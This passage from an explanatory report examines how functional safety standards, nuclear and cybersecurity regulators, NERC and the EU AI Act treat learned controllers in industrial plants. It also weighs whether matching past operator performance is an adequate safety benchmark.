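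The test also provides almost no evidence about rare events. If a plant normally has two unplanned shutdowns a year, it has a 78% chance of running for 45 days without one. With a controller that doubles the shutdown rate, the chance is still 61%. A trial without a shutdown is therefore the most likely result in both cases, and the energy figures would look equally good.

### Functional safety standards

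Functional safety depends on equipment responding correctly to danger, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that do this, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Engineers who follow them list the ways the process could hurt someone, estimate how often each could happen, and compare that estimate with the tolerable frequency set by the owner or the law. If the estimate is too high, they add a safety function and give it a safety integrity level. Each higher level means roughly ten times fewer failures.

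Suppose an owner will tolerate a reactor accident once in 1,000 years, and the temperature reaches the danger limit once in ten years under the operators' control. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one case in 100. If a learned controller cuts energy use by 10% but reaches the limit once a year, an accident would be expected once in 100 years with the same shutdown system. That is ten times the tolerable rate, and comparing the controller's energy use with the operators' would not reveal it. The owner would have to improve the controller or install a shutdown system that fails in at most one case in 1,000.

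Under the safety standard IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless they built it to the standard. This limit applies to PID loops as well as learned controllers, even those with a faultless operating record. A learned controller can therefore run a hazardous process without proof that it is safe, provided that the protection systems can cope with its failures.

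The standard also requires owners to keep the protection sufficiently separate from the controller. This separation lets them retrain the controller without reassessing the shutdown logic, as long as the new version does not push the plant to its limits more often.

IEC standards are voluntary, but laws, permits and contracts often refer to them, and Britain's safety regulator treats IEC 61511 as good practice. Under IEC 61508, engineers can make limited use of a component's operating history as "proven in use" evidence. To support the lowest safety integrity level for continuous operation at 95% confidence, they need about 300,000 failure-free hours, as in the earlier calculation from zero events. The component and its conditions of use must also have stayed essentially the same, so a controller that retrains every night cannot qualify. The evidence also supports an absolute failure rate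 and does not compare the component with human operators.

The standard would be a poor source for such a comparison anyway. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but the standard does not cover human factors in detail.

### New standards for AI in safety systems

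The current edition of IEC 61508, the second, dates from 2010. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third in early 2027. Two of its main parts, on hardware and software, were nearly complete by mid-2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* dates the final text of the hardware part to 29 May, and IEC lists the software part at the same stage on 1 June. IEC is also revising the annex on "proven in use" evidence, with new explanations and examples.

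The new edition will deal with AI explicitly, using classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for this. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A short formula with fitted constants could belong to class I, while a large neural network would be much harder to place there.

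Under BSI's draft scope for the general part, the standard applies to class I. It applies to class II only together with additional requirements in a new specification, TS 22440. BSI's draft scope for the software part also names class III. The final wording may differ from both drafts.

The technical report also grades AI by how it is used. Software that carries out a safety function is at the most demanding end. A setpoint controller would usually belong to a lower grade, for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect how often the plant needs that function, as in the reactor example above.

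The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report as an Indian standard. Its introduction warns that repeated training on observed cases can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. A model could miss the rare storms in the earlier water example this way. The introduction also warns that a model that keeps changing in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The report discusses remedies such as switching to a backup when a detector finds a problem and using a supervising function to keep the system within safe limits.

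TR 5469 provides information but no requirements, which TS 22440 is meant to supply. The first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Most learned controllers in industry would fall under the last category. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the same subjects. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

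### Nuclear regulators

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out a shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two can still reject it.

They sort AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety and by how independently the system acts. When a failure matters and people have time to check each output, as with software that helps design a safety system, the check must be thorough. If nobody can check the output in time, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage. A closed-loop controller for an important reactor system would be in this last group.

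According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They also doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to test. On that view, a few months of good results would not be enough. If the system adapts in service, even successful test results can soon be out of date.

They look to the design of the whole plant instead. Conventional equipment can restrict what the AI commands, and if every permitted command is safe, a failure of the AI is tolerable. Suppose any pump speed between 60% and 80% keeps a component cool enough in all conditions. A limiter that blocks every other speed lets the AI choose freely within that range, and the safety case depends on the limiter. This replaces a constraint on the plant's state, the component's temperature, with a constraint on the AI's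 actions, the pump speeds it can set. It works only where engineers can find a range that is always safe, and a narrow range leaves the AI less room to make savings.

One of their examples shows how a controller with no safety role can still affect safety. An AI system analyses maintenance data for a turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and because each trip can shut down the reactor, the reactor's protection system has to act more often. Regulators want the protection system to be needed rarely, even if it works every time.

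The paper comes closest to comparing AI with past practice when it discusses glove boxes, sealed enclosures in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI that took over the work might damage the enclosure, but workers would receive less radiation. The regulators suggest that the risk may be acceptable if the safety benefit clearly outweighs it. That argument requires an improvement in safety over current practice, so saving energy or labour would not be enough.

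### Cybersecurity agencies and the grid

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary too. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person cannot usefully approve every command from a controller that issues new ones every five minutes. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person must step in.

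They also want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when performance or safety falls too low. An owner could base the performance threshold on the old rules, for example by switching back whenever weekly energy use exceeds the adjusted baseline by a chosen amount. With the 12% daily variation used above and independent days, a weekly average has a standard error of about 4.5%. With a threshold of 7.5%, the owner would wrongly switch off a controller as good as the old rules about once in 20 weeks. The owner would detect a controller that was 5% worse in only 29% of weeks, so the plant might run badly for several weeks before switching back. The safety threshold has to be a measured limit that triggers an immediate response.

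In their network advice, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant for AI to analyse and give the AI no lasting access back in. Advisory software can work this way, but a cloud controller such as Google's has to send commands into the plant. Running the control software on site, as at Drayton Valley, avoids this conflict.

The agencies give their firmest warning about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The controllers described so far are mostly much narrower models that predict or choose numbers, so this advice does not rule them out.

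The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them requires the organisations that run the grid in real time to staff their control rooms with certified operators. This rule does not cover the people who run individual power stations, so it would not stop a station from putting its boiler under closed-loop learned control. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover programmable equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned system that switched lines or adjusted voltages would probably meet that description. NERC also published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024.

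### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets specific, legally binding duties for "high-risk" systems. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants and office buildings are not on the list.

It is less clear whether a learned controller counts as a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines one as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory passage describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. Software that reduces the electricity used by a data centre's chillers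 therefore seems to fall outside the definition. A coagulant controller is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger health but a waterworks cannot function without dosing.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include safety components in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as pressure equipment. A supplier of a high-risk controller for a waterworks therefore has until December 2027 to comply. Controllers already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

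Suppliers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable and representative data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They will also have to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. The Act does not mention the operators' past performance as a threshold, but its wording does not prevent a supplier from choosing it. The supplier would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, so matching the operators would be at most part of the evidence.

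Under the Act, suppliers of infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body. A system can continue to learn without a new assessment if the supplier planned and documented the changes at the start. For a controller that retrains daily, the documents would have to specify what may change and which tests each version must pass. Suppliers must report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports could eventually provide better failure records than voluntary databases do, though near misses would still go unreported.

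### Past practice as a safety standard

The documents differ in how far they allow a comparison with past operation, but a supplier cannot obtain approval under any of them just by showing that a controller does no worse than the operators.

| Document | Binding? | Possible use of past operation |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Where a law, permit or contract refers to them | Failure history of an unchanged component |
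| Paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | No | Weighing AI's risk against a safety benefit |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | No | Threshold for returning to non-AI control |
| NERC standards | Yes | None in the staffing rule |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for listed infrastructure | Test threshold that the supplier may choose |

Railway regulators can accept such comparisons. An EU regulation on railway risk assessment lets a company justify a change by comparing it with a similar existing system, provided that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. Railway engineers also use a French principle, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

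The case for extending this idea to industrial plants is partly practical. Society already tolerates the risk of a plant that runs with a regulator's permission, so a controller that added no risk would leave people no worse off. Requiring a controller to meet an absolute standard could also do harm. If a learned controller caused half as many dangerous pressure peaks as the operators but failed that standard, rejecting it would keep the more dangerous practice in place.

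In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), a functional safety manager at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that anyone who used AI in a safety role today would have to explain why they took the risk. Kindermann added that people might at some point have to explain instead why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. Colleagues disagree, Kindermann noted, about whether that time is far off, has already come for simpler applications, or will never come.

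Using past practice as the safety standard requires knowing how safe the plant was. Records can show this for frequent problems such as small temperature violations. They usually cannot for explosions, because most plants have never had one. If a new controller has had no explosions in two years and the operators had none in 20, both explosion rates are still unknown. Railways can estimate accident rates from long records covering many similar trains, but most chemical plants differ too much from one another to do the same.

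Past practice may also be worse than it needs to be. British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An owner who could prevent most overheating with a cheap extra sensor cannot refuse to install it just because the operators never had one.

Average failure rates can also stay the same while failures start to happen together. Suppose 20 waterworks each have one serious dosing failure every 20 years under their own operators. About one plant fails each year, and its neighbours can send water. If all 20 switch to the same software and a bad update makes them all fail together once in 20 years, each plant's failure rate is unchanged, but the whole region loses its supply on the same day. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise this kind of common-cause failure for AI systems installed at several reactors. A non-regression guarantee that covers each plant separately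 would not rule it out.

These objections are strongest for rare, severe accidents, because neither the operators' record nor a trial includes enough of them to compare. For energy use, product quality and frequent small violations, past practice is a reasonable minimum. For severe accidents, an owner can still compare how often the old and new controllers bring the plant close to its shutdown limits. This happens far more often than accidents do, and under IEC 61511 its frequency determines how reliable the separate protection has to be.
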